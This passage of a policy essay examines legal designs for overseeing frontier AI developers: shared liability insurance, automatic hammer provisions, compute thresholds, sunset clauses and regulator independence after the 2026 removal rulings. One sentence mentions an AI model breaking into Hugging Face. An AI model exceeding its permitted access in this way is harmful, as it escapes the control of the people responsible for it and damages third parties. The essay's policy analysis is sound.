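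Suppose, with invented numbers, that developer A is worth $100 billion and causes $160 billion of harm. A pays everything it has, which leaves $60 billion for the other three developers to cover. They split it in proportion to their risk scores, which come from an official formula. B scores 5 and pays $30 billion, C scores 3 and pays $18 billion, and D scores 2 and pays $12 billion. Under the nuclear rule of equal shares, each would pay $20 billion.

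This gives B a reason to worry about A's safety. If A has a 1 per cent chance of such an accident each year, B's expected cost is $300 million a year, and halving A's risk would be worth $150 million a year to B. Friedman hopes that developers would respond by sharing safety tools and agreeing to outside audits. He suggests exempting such agreements from antitrust law, which restricts cooperation between competitors. A would still have to let a rival, or an auditor working for its rivals, inspect its models.

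C also has a reason to lower its own score, because a drop from 3 to 2 would cut its share from $18 billion to about $13.3 billion. But the formula Friedman suggests uses the computing power and size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. C could therefore lower its score by training a smaller model, but not by protecting a large one better. Cyber insurers made a similar mistake when they set premiums by revenue. A better formula would measure safeguards, which somebody would have to inspect.

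A developer might take more risks if it expected its rivals to pay. Friedman's main answer is that the rivals would pay only after the developer had lost everything, so it would have as much to lose as it does now. He adds that it might sometimes be better to save a developer that was close to an important safety discovery, or whose technology a less careful company might buy. The others could then start paying earlier, say once A had paid $40 billion. But A would keep $60 billion it would otherwise have lost, which weakens its reason to be careful. Friedman suggests that A could repay the others over time. He also considers letting an official decide when the others should start paying, which would bring back the discretion that these measures are meant to avoid.

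Nuclear power provides some evidence that shared liability makes companies watch one another. In a blog post, Devanney argues that after Three Mile Island the operators realised they were insuring each other under Price-Anderson, and set up INPO to inspect every plant. But at the time an accident elsewhere could cost an operator at most $5 million per reactor in retrospective premiums, which seems too little to explain such a large effort. Operators had more to lose if another accident turned the public against nuclear power or led to much stricter rules. Trout mentions both pressures. Friedman's scheme would put far more money at stake, so it might work better, but the nuclear record is weak evidence for it.

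### How far the comparison holds

The United States had 94 operating reactors at 56 sites in 2020. An inspector can return to the same reactor for decades and apply lessons from it to similar plants elsewhere. Frontier AI developers replace their models within months, so an insurer would have to keep relearning what the models can do, although a developer's security and testing procedures may change more slowly. Nuclear insurers had no accident statistics and relied on expert judgement, so the lack of such statistics for AI is a smaller obstacle than it seems.

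The nuclear industry also has many more companies and plants to share a loss than frontier AI does. If five frontier developers each owed $158 million after an accident, they would raise only $790 million. To raise $15 billion, each would have to pay $3 billion. Each could probably afford more than a power company can, but if one failed, a much larger share of the money would go unpaid.

A nuclear accident is easier to identify than an AI incident. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* predicts disputes over what counts as an "AI incident" and how much cover each level of severity requires. It is also clear which nuclear plant has melted down, but when an AI model broke into Hugging Face, it was unclear at first whose model it was.

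The most important difference is that operating a reactor requires a licence. Insurance is a condition of that licence, so the NRC can stop an uninsured company from operating. Frontier developers in the United States need no licence to train a model, so the government would need another way to stop a developer that refused to comply with an insurance mandate. Reason's *Insuring Nuclear Safety* proposed abolishing the NRC, repealing Price-Anderson and letting an organisation that answered to insurers set safety standards. Congress never adopted this proposal, so the nuclear record provides no evidence that insurers can manage without a regulator.

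Critics of Price-Anderson call its liability cap an unjustified subsidy because it spares the industry part of the cost of the worst accidents. Supporters reply that victims get a secure source of money, possibly sooner than they would through ordinary lawsuits. Congress originally needed the cap to persuade companies to build reactors. Frontier AI developers are already building their models without a cap, so the public would get less in return for granting them one.

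### What the government has had to do

Congress set an expiry date on the authority to cover new reactors, and has extended it repeatedly.

| Year of law | Authority extended to | Main change to the insurance |
|---|---|---|
| 1964 | 1967 | None |
| 1965 | 1977 | Public money shrinks as private cover grows |
| 1975 | 1987 | Retrospective premiums of up to $5 million per reactor |
| 1988 | 2002 | Maximum raised to $63 million |
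| 2003 | 2004 | None |
| 2005 | 2025 | Maximum raised to $95.8 million |
| 2024 | 2065 | None |

The Congressional Research Service counts only five extensions, presumably leaving out those of 1964 and 2003. On the dates that Arceneaux and colleagues give, the authority ran out in 1987, in 2002 and again before the 2005 law, each time before Congress renewed it. Reactors that already had cover kept it, because their cover lasts as long as they operate. An AI law could use the same rule to keep existing developers insured if Congress failed to renew it, as long as the duty to insure applied to the developer and all its later models.

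Under the 1965 and 1975 laws, the government's share of the cover for large reactors fell as private insurance and retrospective premiums grew, so public money left the scheme without a separate decision to withdraw it. The government's share reached zero in November 1982, when the NRC licensed the 80th large reactor. Eighty premiums of $5 million came to $400 million, which together with $160 million of private insurance equalled the old $560 million limit.

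Officials still have regular work to do. The NRC must adjust the retrospective premiums for inflation at least every five years. After a very large accident, a federal court would have to approve a plan before payments exceeded 15 per cent of the available money. If the damage seemed likely to exceed the cap, the president would have to send Congress a plan for compensating the victims in full, and Congress would have to decide whether to fund it.

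In 2021 the NRC recommended extending this scheme by only ten years, largely because companies were starting to deploy new reactor designs, according to Morgan Lewis' *NRC Concludes No Major Congressional Changes Necessary to Price-Anderson Act* (2021). Congress instead extended it by forty years. The nuclear industry wanted the law to continue because it considers the limit on liability essential for building new reactors. AI developers would have less reason to defend an insurance mandate that did not limit their liability. A cap might win their support and make the mandate last longer, but victims or taxpayers would then bear the losses above it.

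## Can a law act by itself, through triggers and expiry dates?

The government's share of American nuclear insurance fell to zero in 1982 under conditions Congress had set in advance. Congress had used a self-executing trigger, a clause that brings a legal consequence into force when a stated event occurs, without a new decision. Legislatures can use such triggers so that a strict rule applies, instead of no rule, when an official fails to act.

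Normally, a legislature tells an agency to write a rule by a certain date, and if the agency misses the date, nothing changes. By Mastrodimos's (2023) count, federal agencies have missed more than 1,400 statutory deadlines. The Congressional Research Service's *Agency Delay* (2018) describes lawsuits by the people affected as the main remedy. But somebody has to sue, and a judge who agrees will usually order the agency to finish its rule, which can take years more.

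A hammer provision automatically imposes a strict default rule if an agency misses its deadline for writing one. It changes who gains from delay. Suppose a developer would lose $10 million a year under the default rule, $4 million under the rule the agency is likely to write, and nothing without a rule. With an ordinary deadline, each year of delay saves the developer $4 million. With a hammer, each year of delay past the deadline costs it $6 million more than the agency's rule would, so it has a reason to give the agency data and help it finish.

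### The hazardous waste law of 1984

The Resource Conservation and Recovery Act of 1976 (RCRA) required the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to write rules for hazardous waste by April 1978. The agency issued them between 1980 and 1983, some under court order, according to *New Approach Needed to Manage the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act* (1988), a review by Congress's audit office, the GAO. Congress lost patience and passed the Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments, which President Reagan signed on 8 November 1984. Ottinger, who had just left Congress, calls their passage a remarkable feat under an administration that wanted less regulation in *Strengthening of the Resource Conservation and Recovery Act in 1984* (1985). Mugdan and Adler, both lawyers at the EPA, concluded in *The 1984 RCRA Amendments* that Congress no longer trusted the agency and had decided to act as its own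 regulator.

The amendments set 76 deadlines, eight of them with hammers. The most important hammers concerned land disposal, which mostly meant burying waste or leaving it in ponds. Land disposal was the cheapest method, but the waste tended to leak into groundwater. Rosbe and Gulley (1984), in *The Hazardous and Solid Waste Amendments of 1984*, describe what would happen if the EPA did nothing.

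| Waste | Deadline | Default if the EPA did nothing | What the EPA did |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste from small producers | March 1986 | Basic rules on tracking and disposal, written by Congress | Met the deadline |
| Solvents and dioxins | November 1986 | Ban on land disposal, except in deep wells | Met the deadline |
| A list of other dangerous wastes taken from California's rules | July 1987 | Ban on land disposal, except in deep wells | Met the deadline |
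| First third of the remaining wastes | August 1988 | Landfills and ponds only at modern sites, and only if the producer certified that it had no practical alternative | Issued rules in August 1988 |
| Second third | June 1989 | The same | Issued rules in June 1989 |
| Last third | May 1990 | Ban on land disposal | Issued rules on 8 May 1990 |

The EPA could avoid a ban by setting a treatment standard, and companies could then bury any waste that met it. If the country had too little treatment capacity for a particular waste, the agency could postpone the ban on it for up to two years.

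GAO found that by April 1988 the EPA had met three of the four hammer deadlines that had passed, but only 24 of the 62 ordinary ones. It missed the fourth hammer deadline, which was for deciding requests from companies that wanted their waste taken off the hazardous list and had temporary exemptions while they waited. The EPA decided 147 of the 150 requests in time, and the other three exemptions ended automatically.

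Four deadlines are a very small sample. If the EPA had been no more likely to meet a hammer deadline than an ordinary one, it would still have met at least three of the four about 16 per cent of the time. Congress probably also put hammers on the tasks it cared about most. EPA officials said in 1984 that they were already working on rules for small producers and on a ban on wastes that could not safely go into the ground.

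The later record is more persuasive. According to Needleman (1994), in *Chemical Waste Management, Inc. v. U.S. Environmental Protection Agency*, each of the last three sets of rules came out in the month it was due, and the EPA issued the final set on the day the complete ban would have begun. The amendments also required the agency to do the same kind of work for any waste it added to the hazardous list after 1984, writing treatment standards within six months, but no ban would follow if it was late. The agency missed that deadline and an environmental group sued, according to EPA's *Historical Information about the Hazardous Waste Land Disposal Restrictions (LDR) Program*.

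The EPA neglected other work to meet these deadlines. It thought that about 2,500 waste facilities might be leaking, but Congress had set no date for cleaning them up. GAO found that the agency had made very little progress and that the clean-up could last until 2025. The law also gave the EPA dates for issuing permits but none for supervising the closure of old landfills, so the closures had to wait.

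Haste probably made some of the rules worse. In 1990 the EPA let companies treat many ignitable, corrosive and reactive wastes by diluting them, although it knew that toxic substances could remain. Needleman attributes this decision partly to pressure from the hammers. A federal appeals court struck down parts of the rule in 1992.

Officials also had to enforce whatever rule took effect. GAO put land disposal facilities' compliance with the main requirements at about 50 per cent. Mugdan and Adler describe an earlier rule that let factories store waste for 90 days without a permit. The EPA treated a missing date on a drum as a minor violation, so a factory that kept its waste too long could avoid a serious charge by leaving the drums undated. Mugdan and Adler expected even more difficulty enforcing the 1984 law, which allowed small producers 180 days, or 270 if they shipped the waste a long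 way.

### Hammers and lawsuits

Lipton (2026), in *Statutory Hammers*, argues that hammers are now also useful for discouraging lawsuits. A company that persuades a court to strike down an ordinary rule usually ends up with no rule to follow. If the statute contains a hammer, the strict default applies instead, so the company has less reason to sue. Lipton works at the Roosevelt Institute, a progressive think tank, and thinks Congress should consider hammers in any AI law.

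His evidence comes from two parts of the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 law that followed the financial crisis. For mortgages, Congress wrote strict standards into the statute, such as a duty to check that borrowers could repay. The standards would take effect automatically unless a new consumer agency issued its own rules within 18 months of opening. Lenders sent the agency large amounts of data, the agency adjusted its limits on fees for small loans in response, and nobody sued. By 2024 the lenders were defending the rules in the Supreme Court.

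Congress required only that the fees shops pay on debit card purchases be "reasonable and proportional" to cost. The Federal Reserve proposed a cap of 12 cents per transaction but settled on 21 cents plus 0.05 per cent of the price. Retailers sued for a lower cap and lost. In a second suit, a judge in North Dakota struck down the rule in 2025, and the case is now on appeal. Lipton argues that if the statute had contained a default cap of 10 cents, some cap would have survived any lawsuit.

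This comparison is weaker than it looks. Mortgage lenders had just helped to cause a financial crisis and were in a poor position to fight regulation. Retailers, who wanted stricter regulation, brought the debit card suits, and a default of 10 cents would have given them more reason to challenge a cap of 21 cents. Industry groups and environmentalists both challenged the EPA's 1990 rule in court despite the 1984 hammers. In an AI law, a hammer would probably discourage developers from challenging a moderate rule but encourage safety groups to challenge a weak one.

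Even with a hammer, an administration that opposed AI regulation could meet the deadline with a rule that required almost nothing. Congress partly guarded against this in 1984 by limiting what the EPA could approve. For example, the agency could exempt a method of burying untreated solvents only if someone showed "to a reasonable degree of certainty" that nothing hazardous would escape from the site. An AI law could set a minimum that the agency may tighten but not relax. Lipton expects Congress would find this harder to agree on than a hammer, because supporters of a hammer can assure opponents that the agency may still soften it.

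Other lawyers prefer different remedies for delay. Sylvester (2024) would have courts enforce ordinary deadlines, and Wu (2025), in *Statutory Deadlines for Agency Regulation*, would reward agencies that meet them. Neither approach risks banning something by accident. But the EPA's court-ordered standards for landfills came four years late, and a reward may not persuade an agency whose leaders do not want the rule.

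### Why the automatic budget cuts did not hold

Congress has also used triggers to bind itself, with less success. A 1985 law known as Gramm-Rudman-Hollings set a federal deficit limit that would fall each year and reach zero in 1991. If forecasters expected the deficit to exceed the limit by more than $10 billion, automatic spending cuts would follow.

The law gave the head of GAO, Charles Bowsher, the job of determining the cuts. In *Bowsher v. Synar* (1986), the Supreme Court held that Congress could not give him this executive power because it could remove him from office. Even automatic cuts needed an official with the legal authority to declare them. In 1987 Congress gave the job to the president's budget office and moved the date for a zero deficit to 1993. In 1990 it replaced the deficit targets with limits on spending. The deficit in 1991 was about $269 billion.

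Officials also found ways to avoid the cuts without saving money. The cuts depended on a deficit forecast, so an optimistic forecast could prevent them. Congress moved a military payday from the start of one fiscal year to the end of the previous one, which made the later year's deficit look smaller.

The Budget Control Act of 2011 gave a committee of 12 members of Congress until that November to agree on at least $1.2 trillion of savings over ten years. If they failed, automatic cuts would begin in January 2013. The committee did not agree, and Congress delayed the cuts by two months, but they took effect in March 2013 and removed about $85 billion from that year's budget. Laws passed in 2013, 2015, 2018 and 2019 raised the spending limits, so the trigger saved money for a time, but less than planned.

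The budget cuts affected programmes that members of Congress wanted to protect, and those members could vote to cancel the cuts. The 1984 bans applied to companies that produced waste, which could have escaped them only if Congress had passed a new Act. An AI trigger would probably fall between these two cases. Developers could not repeal it themselves, but many legislators would want to repeal it if it switched off a model that thousands of firms used.

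### Counting computing power

Several AI laws already use the amount of computation spent on training to determine which models or companies have duties, without an official first having to judge each model's danger. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. California's S.B. 53 sets its threshold at 10²⁶.

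A developer can estimate the number before it starts training, with a common rule of thumb:

*C* = 6 × *N* × *D*

Here *C* is the number of operations, *N* is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable values), and *D* is the number of tokens (fragments of text) it trains on. Training a model with 1 trillion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10²⁵ operations, above the European threshold but below the Californian one. Training it on 20 trillion tokens takes 1.2 × 10²⁶, above both.

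A developer can therefore avoid a threshold by using slightly less data, or by arguing that a later round of training does not count. It also keeps the records that anyone else would need to check the figure. Under the EU law, the developer itself must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold. It may argue that its model is not dangerous, and the Commission then has to decide.

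Falling prices change whom a threshold covers. According to *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, a paper from the Institute for Law & AI, training a model with 10²⁶ operations cost roughly $100 million in 2023. If the price halved every two years (a rate chosen for illustration), the same training would cost $25 million in 2027, and the threshold would cover much smaller companies. California's S.B. 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have avoided this by covering only models that also cost more than $100 million to train. But under that test, a model as powerful as one covered in 2023 would be exempt in 2027 because it cost less to train.

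Computing power used in training has also become a less reliable guide to what a model can do. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, get part of their ability from computing power used after training. Some recent proposals therefore use a company's total spending on AI research or computing.

### Waiting for a cheap test

A capability threshold is based on what a model can do, and many companies already use such thresholds in their own safety commitments. It measures danger more directly than a count of operations does, but somebody has to test the model. Human experts do much of this testing by hand today, which a large company can afford more easily than a small one. The Institute for Law & AI paper gives an example of a bill that would fine anyone who exported certain models without permission. The bill would cover models that cost more than $10 million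 in computing to train and that either raised an untrained person's chance of making a pathogen by 50 per cent or halved the cost of making one.

The paper therefore proposes an "automatability trigger", under which a rule takes effect only once AI tools can do most of the work of complying with it. In its sample clause, the bill would take effect one month after the Secretary of Commerce determined that a suitable tool existed. The tool would have to identify the models the bill covers, missing no more than 1 per cent of them and wrongly flagging no more than 1 per cent of other models. It would also have to cost no more than $10,000 per model and be available to every firm on fair terms.

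This would limit the burden on small firms and give companies a reason to build such tools. The paper, written by two people who say they disagree about most AI regulation, acknowledges that the rule could come too late if dangerous models arrived before the tool did.

Unlike a hammer, the trigger requires the Secretary to make a finding before the law takes effect, so an administration that dislikes regulation can block the law by doing nothing. The paper's sample clause leaves the finding to the Secretary's "reasonable discretion". Congress could fix this by adding a latest start date, such as 1 January 2029, when the law would take effect even without a finding.

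The accuracy standard may be a bigger problem. To be 95 per cent confident that a tool misses no more than 1 per cent of dangerous models, testers would have to try it on about 300 models known to be dangerous and see it catch every one. Nobody has 300 such models. Testers could make many variants of a few, but a tool that caught those might still miss a new kind of model.

### A sample clause and the people it needs

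Suppose Congress passed this invented clause:

1. From 1 January 2029, no developer may sell access to an AI model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations unless the model has a current safety certificate.
2. A licensed assessor must issue the certificate if the model stays below the danger threshold in the official test. Each certificate lasts 12 months.
3. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal office that evaluates AI models, must publish the official test by 1 July 2028. If it does not, assessors must use the test printed in this Act.
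4. A court must fine a developer that breaks this rule $2 million a day.

No official has to order a halt, but the clause still needs people to act.

| Who must act | What they must do | Result if they do not |
|---|---|---|
| The developer | Count the operations used in training | The model may escape the law unnoticed |
| CAISI | Publish the official test | The test in the Act applies |
| CAISI | License assessors | Nobody can issue a certificate, so the developer cannot sell |
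| A licensed assessor | Test the model and certify the result | The developer cannot sell |
| Staff, customers or rivals | Notice a sale without a certificate | The sale continues |
| A government lawyer | Take the developer to court | The sale continues |
| A judge | Find a breach and impose the fine | The sale continues |

Although the clause is strict if officials neglect testing, it is lenient if they neglect enforcement. Congress could partly make up for weak enforcement by letting private citizens sue, as the 1984 waste law did for some dangerous sites. It could also presume that the clause covers any large developer that cannot show its count. Otherwise a developer could gain from keeping poor records, as factories did when they left their drums undated.

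If CAISI had no money or staff to carry out its duty to license assessors, the clause would stop every developer from selling its largest models, including the safe ones. Congress would then face great pressure to suspend the whole clause. The clause would be more likely to last if, by default, it let assessors with an equivalent licence from a state or an allied country do the work.

The test written into the Act would also be at least a year or two old when assessors first used it. That is tolerable if the test errs on the strict side, because developers would then have a reason to press CAISI for a better one, whereas they would benefit from further delay if the test had become too easy.

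### Protection that expires and permission that expires

A sunset clause ends a law or power on a set date unless the legislature or an official renews it. If nobody acts, the public loses the protection of a law that kept it safe, but a dangerous activity stops if the expired law was what permitted it.

America's chemical security programme lost its legal basis when it reached its expiry date. From 2007, the Chemical Facility Anti-Terrorism Standards required plants that held dangerous chemicals to report them to the Department of Homeland Security, write security plans and accept inspections. Congress had set an expiry date and postponed it several times. In July 2023 the House voted 409 to 1 to postpone it again. Supporters in the Senate tried to pass the extension through a fast procedure that required every senator's consent, but Senator Rand Paul objected. The authority ended on 28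 July, and the department could no longer inspect some 3,200 high-risk sites or require them to check staff against a terrorist watch list. Two years later Congress had still not renewed it.

The chemical industry's main trade group and nearly everyone in the House wanted to keep this programme, but a single senator's objection blocked a quick renewal, whereas repealing a permanent law would have required majorities in both houses and the president's signature.

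The draft Great American Artificial Intelligence Act would create the same risk for AI. Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, announced it in 2026. According to Cato's review of the draft, developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue would have to publish their safety plans, report on each new model, and hire independent verification organisations, which are private assessors whose credentials the government has approved. Most of these provisions would expire after three years, as would the section that establishes CAISI in law and raises its budget to $100 million a year. Their audits would start a year after the law passed and take place twice a year, so each developer would go through only four or five before the requirement expired.

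The draft's limits on state AI laws would also expire after three years, which would give developers a reason to support renewal. But the chemical industry's support for renewal was not enough to secure it. The draft would give one protection for companies a longer term, extending until 2035 a law that shields firms from antitrust claims when they share information about cyber threats.

One argument for a three-year limit is that a law written in 2026 may fit the AI models of 2029 badly, and an expiry date makes Congress reconsider it. But Cato, a libertarian think tank that likes much of the draft, suggests the limit may be the draft's greatest weakness, because the whole system would depend on the politics of the moment. Congress could instead require a review after three years and keep the duties in force until it votes to change them.

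The 1984 waste law ended the temporary approval under which many existing landfills were operating on 8 November 1985, unless the owner had applied for a full permit and certified that the site met the rules on monitoring groundwater and on having money for a clean-up. An owner who did nothing lost the right to accept waste, and the EPA did not have to prove that the landfill was dangerous. GAO found that many sites were closing because their owners could not meet the stricter standards or wanted to avoid them.

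The yearly certificate in the sample clause would work in the same way. Refusing a first certificate would be easier than letting an old one lapse, because a new model has no customers yet. Once thousands of firms relied on the model, they would ask Congress for an extension. A developer whose certificate had lapsed would also still have the model. The waste rules required owners to look after a landfill after it closed, and an AI law would need a similar duty to keep the model secure. Somebody would have to check that the developer was not still using the model internally or letting others copy it.

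### When a trigger fires wrongly

Even an accurate test can produce mostly false alarms when the danger is rare. Suppose assessors test 1,000 models a year, five of them are dangerous, and the test meets the 1 per cent limits in the Institute for Law & AI's sample clause. The test would catch almost all of the five but also flag about ten harmless models, so two-thirds of the models it stopped would be safe.

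Automatic rules can also conflict. Rosbe and Gulley pointed out that the 1984 amendments would send up to 15 million more tons of waste a year from small producers to licensed facilities, just as other provisions were forcing many of those facilities to close. They doubted that Congress had considered the two together. An AI law could create the same problem if it required every developer to get a certificate in the same month, before there were enough assessors.

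A threshold is easier to correct if an agency can change it without a new law, but the agency could then raise it until it covered nobody. The draft Act would only let CAISI suggest new definitions to Congress, which avoids this danger but could leave an outdated number in force for years. Congress could instead let the agency lower the threshold on its own but require a congressional vote to raise it. This would protect the public from a lax agency, but small developers could become subject to the law without such a vote.

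The 1984 law's limits on postponement are a useful model for handling individual false alarms. The EPA could delay a ban on a particular waste only for a lack of treatment capacity, and for no more than two years at first. An AI law could let an official suspend a halt once, for 90 days, if a second assessor found an error in the first test. The halt would then return automatically unless the model had passed a new test, so the official could not keep a dangerous model on sale by repeatedly extending the deadline.

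## Could an AI regulator be as independent as a central bank?

A law whose measures take effect automatically still leaves some decisions to officials, such as when to rewrite a danger test or suspend a halt. They offer little protection if the government can dismiss them for a decision it dislikes. Many countries have dealt with a similar problem in monetary policy by making their central banks independent. The United States can no longer simply copy that arrangement for AI, because the Supreme Court ruled on 29 June 2026 that the president may dismiss the heads of agencies that enforce the law against private companies.

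### What insulates a central bank

The independence of the Federal Reserve, the American central bank, rests on several features, and each has a possible equivalent for AI.

| Feature | At the Federal Reserve | At an AI regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Long, staggered terms | Seven governors serve 14 years each, and one term ends every two years | Members outlast the president who appointed them |
| Removal protection | The president may remove a governor only "for cause" | The president cannot dismiss a member for halting a popular model |
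| Its own income | It earns interest on the bonds it holds and sets its own budget | Frontier developers pay a yearly fee |
| A narrow mandate | Stable prices, maximum employment and moderate long-term interest rates | Preventing a short list of catastrophes |
| A published target | Inflation of 2 per cent | A maximum level of risk, if anyone can measure it |

Staggered terms delay a president's control of a board. A president who replaced Federal Reserve governors only as their terms ended would fill two of the seven seats in four years and would not have appointed a majority until late in a second term. Governors often leave early, so presidents get more appointments. On a five-member AI commission with five-year terms, one seat would come up each year, and the majority could change in a president's third year.

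A fee on AI developers could solve the pay problem that Thomas describes. Fifty engineers at $1 million each would cost $50 million a year, or $10 million from each of five developers. The regulator would then not need annual funding from Congress, although Congress would still have to exempt it from civil service pay limits. The fee should not depend on how many models the regulator approves, because the regulator would then earn more by approving more.

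Several people have proposed bodies with some of these features. In 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework under which an independent oversight body would license companies developing advanced general-purpose models. Senators Michael Bennet and Peter Welch proposed a five-member federal commission for digital platforms, with a remit that included AI. *The AI Power Paradox* (2023), by Ian Bremmer and Mustafa Suleyman, proposed a global AI board modelled partly on the Financial Stability Board, where central banks and finance ministries coordinate. All these proposals were made before the 2026 rulings, at a time when an independent commission was a standard American design.

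### Does independence lower inflation?

The best-known evidence comes from *Central Bank Independence and Macroeconomic Performance*, in which Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers (1993) compared rich countries between 1955 and 1988. Inflation averaged about 3 per cent in Germany and Switzerland, which had the most independent central banks, and about 8 per cent in Spain and New Zealand, which had some of the least independent. Growth and unemployment showed no such pattern, so low inflation seemed to have no economic downside.

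A law granting independence may not be enough to make a regulator independent in practice. Cukierman, Webb and Neyapti (1992) scored the central bank laws of 72 countries and found that stronger legal protection was associated with lower inflation in rich countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, how often governors lost their jobs was a better predictor of inflation. This suggests judging an AI regulator's independence by how often governments dismiss its leaders as well as by its statute.

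Independence and low inflation could also share a cause. Germans remembered the hyperinflation of 1923, and a public that hates inflation may both demand an independent central bank and punish politicians who let prices rise. This is close to Adam Posen's argument that the bank needs a coalition to defend it. Campillo and Miron (1997) found that central bank independence explained little once they controlled for other differences between countries, such as openness to trade and past inflation. Bolhuis and his colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by comparing changes of governor. But a government that picks a governor for political reasons may also be spending too much, which raises inflation by itself.

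Acemoglu, Johnson and colleagues (2008) offer a way to reconcile some of these results. They argue that central bank independence helps most where politicians face moderate constraints, because politicians under weak constraints ignore the reform and those under strong constraints were already making fairly good policy. If the same is true of AI, legal independence would protect a regulator from a government that is tempted to interfere but usually obeys the law, and would do much less against one willing to defy its own statutes.

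### Why the president can now dismiss most regulators

For 90 years Congress could protect the leaders of many agencies from dismissal. In *Humphrey's Executor* (1935), the Supreme Court held that President Roosevelt could fire a member of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices unfair business practices, only for a cause listed in the statute. In 2020, Justice Elena Kagan counted as many as 48 agencies with such protection, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Humphrey's Executor Overturned* (2026).

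In March 2025 President Trump fired the FTC's two Democratic members, Rebecca Slaughter and Alvaro Bedoya. He told them that keeping them was inconsistent with his administration's priorities, and did not accuse them of neglect or misconduct. Slaughter sued, and in *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) six of the nine Supreme Court justices sided with Trump and overruled the 1935 decision.

Chief Justice John Roberts reasoned that the Constitution gives all executive power to one president, who cannot carry out the laws alone. Officials who help him are using his power, so he must be able to remove them. Roberts cited a 1789 debate in the first Congress and a 1926 ruling about a dismissed postmaster. The 1935 ruling had avoided this conclusion by calling the FTC's work partly legislative and partly judicial. Roberts replied that an agency uses executive power whenever it carries out an instruction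 from Congress against private parties. The FTC does so by writing binding rules, judging cases itself and suing companies.

He also argued that voters should know whom to blame when an agency does badly. He doubted that independence frees an agency from politics, since one the president doesn't control tends to do what Congress wants instead.

An AI regulator that wrote testing rules, ordered halts or fined developers would fall under this ruling. The president could dismiss its members for halting a model or for refusing to halt one.

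Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Kagan and Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, dissented. She pointed out that the Constitution has no clause on dismissing officials and that more than a dozen presidents had accepted independent commissions. In her view, Congress may pursue stability and impartial enforcement as well as accountability to the president. She added that the president had other ways to influence the FTC, such as choosing its chair and shaping its budget.

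Sotomayor's dissent also explains why the other protections do not work well without removal protection. Even if a statute requires members from both parties, a president can fire everyone from the other party and leave the seats empty. A president can also cut short a long term. Roberts himself wrote that, without removal protection, a term is "a ceiling on his time in office, not a floor". The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which can shut down an uninsured reactor, is on Sotomayor's list of agencies that will probably lose their independence.

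Justice Neil Gorsuch joined the majority but saw a danger in the result. Congress had given independent agencies broad power to write rules, and "now the pen ultimately rests in the President's hand", as Talking Points Memo's *SCOTUS Officially Kills Precedent that Protected Agencies from a Vengeful President* quotes him. If Congress lets an agency decide which AI models are too dangerous, it in effect gives that decision to the president. Congress would probably need two-thirds of both houses to take the power back, because the president could veto a repeal.

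### Why the Federal Reserve kept its protection

In August 2025 Trump tried to fire Lisa Cook, a governor of the Federal Reserve whose term runs to 2038. He said she might have made false statements on mortgage agreements from before she joined the board. She sued, and a district court ordered that she stay in office while the case continued. In *Trump v. Cook* (2026), issued the same day as the FTC ruling, five Supreme Court justices left that order in place.

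Roberts again wrote for the majority, holding that courts may review whether the president has a real cause for removal and that the cause must be substantial. Whether it is substantial depends partly on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to the governor's duties. The president must also explain the evidence and give the governor a chance to respond by a stated deadline. Trump's post that Cook "must resign, now!!!" did neither. The majority did not decide whether the allegations were true or would justify removal, and Trump may try again to remove her after giving her a fair chance to reply.

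The case shows how removal protection makes an override harder. Ten months after Trump's letter, Cook was still in office. A president who wanted to replace a majority of the board against its will would have to find a cause for each dismissal and defend it in court. But it may be easier to change interest-rate policy by removing leaders of the 12 regional reserve banks, who take turns voting on rates. Good Authority's *SCOTUS stays Cook slaughter* points out that the justices did not say whether those leaders are protected too.

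The government had not asked the Court to strike down the governors' protection, but Justice Clarence Thomas argued in dissent that it was unconstitutional. The majority responded by citing the First and Second Banks of the United States, which Congress chartered in 1791 and 1816 and kept largely out of the president's control. The president appointed only five of the Second Bank's 25 directors. According to Roberts, the founders knew that even a suspicion of political interference could damage the currency, and the Federal Reserve follows that tradition.

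Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who had joined the majority in the FTC case, saw "serious tension" between the two rulings. The FTC ruling applies the same rule to every agency that enforces the law against private parties, while the other makes an exception for the Federal Reserve. She asked how history could support both, and whether it might support other exceptions. Only Roberts and Justice Brett Kavanaugh were in both majorities.

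Her objection is strong, because the Federal Reserve also regulates banks and can seek penalties of up to $1 million a day, which looks like executive power under the FTC ruling. The majority's history may explain why Congress can protect people who set interest rates, but it does much less to explain why the same people may supervise banks without answering to the president. Kavanaugh argued, more practically, that the matter should be settled because doubt about the Federal Reserve's status could cause economic turmoil.

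The exception is unlikely to help an AI regulator. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that the Court might judge other agencies by whether a similar body existed in the founding era, and it is hard to think of an eighteenth-century body that tested dangerous inventions. Giving the job to the Federal Reserve would also be legally risky, because the majority declined to endorse adding powers that have little to do with monetary policy.

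### What an American designer can still use

Congress could still create an independent body that only investigates and reports, because the FTC ruling left room for agencies that help Congress without using executive power. Such a body could test models that developers submitted voluntarily and publish its findings, even if the president objected. It could not order a halt. A law that made a halt follow automatically from its findings would resemble the arrangement the Supreme Court rejected in *Bowsher v. Synar*, in which Congress had let the head of GAO determine automatic budget cuts.

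Congress can also make it harder for a regulator to act without broad agreement. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) suggests requiring larger majorities and a minimum attendance for votes. Suppose an AI commission has five members, at most three from one party, and needs four votes to release a model that has failed a danger test. If the president fires the two members from the opposing party, the remaining three cannot release the model, so it stays halted until the Senate confirms a new member.

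But if the commission needed four votes to impose a halt, the same two dismissals would prevent it from halting anything. Requiring a larger majority therefore protects the public only if the law is strict by default and the votes are needed to relax it. Even then, the president's appointees could decline to take a developer to court for ignoring the halt.

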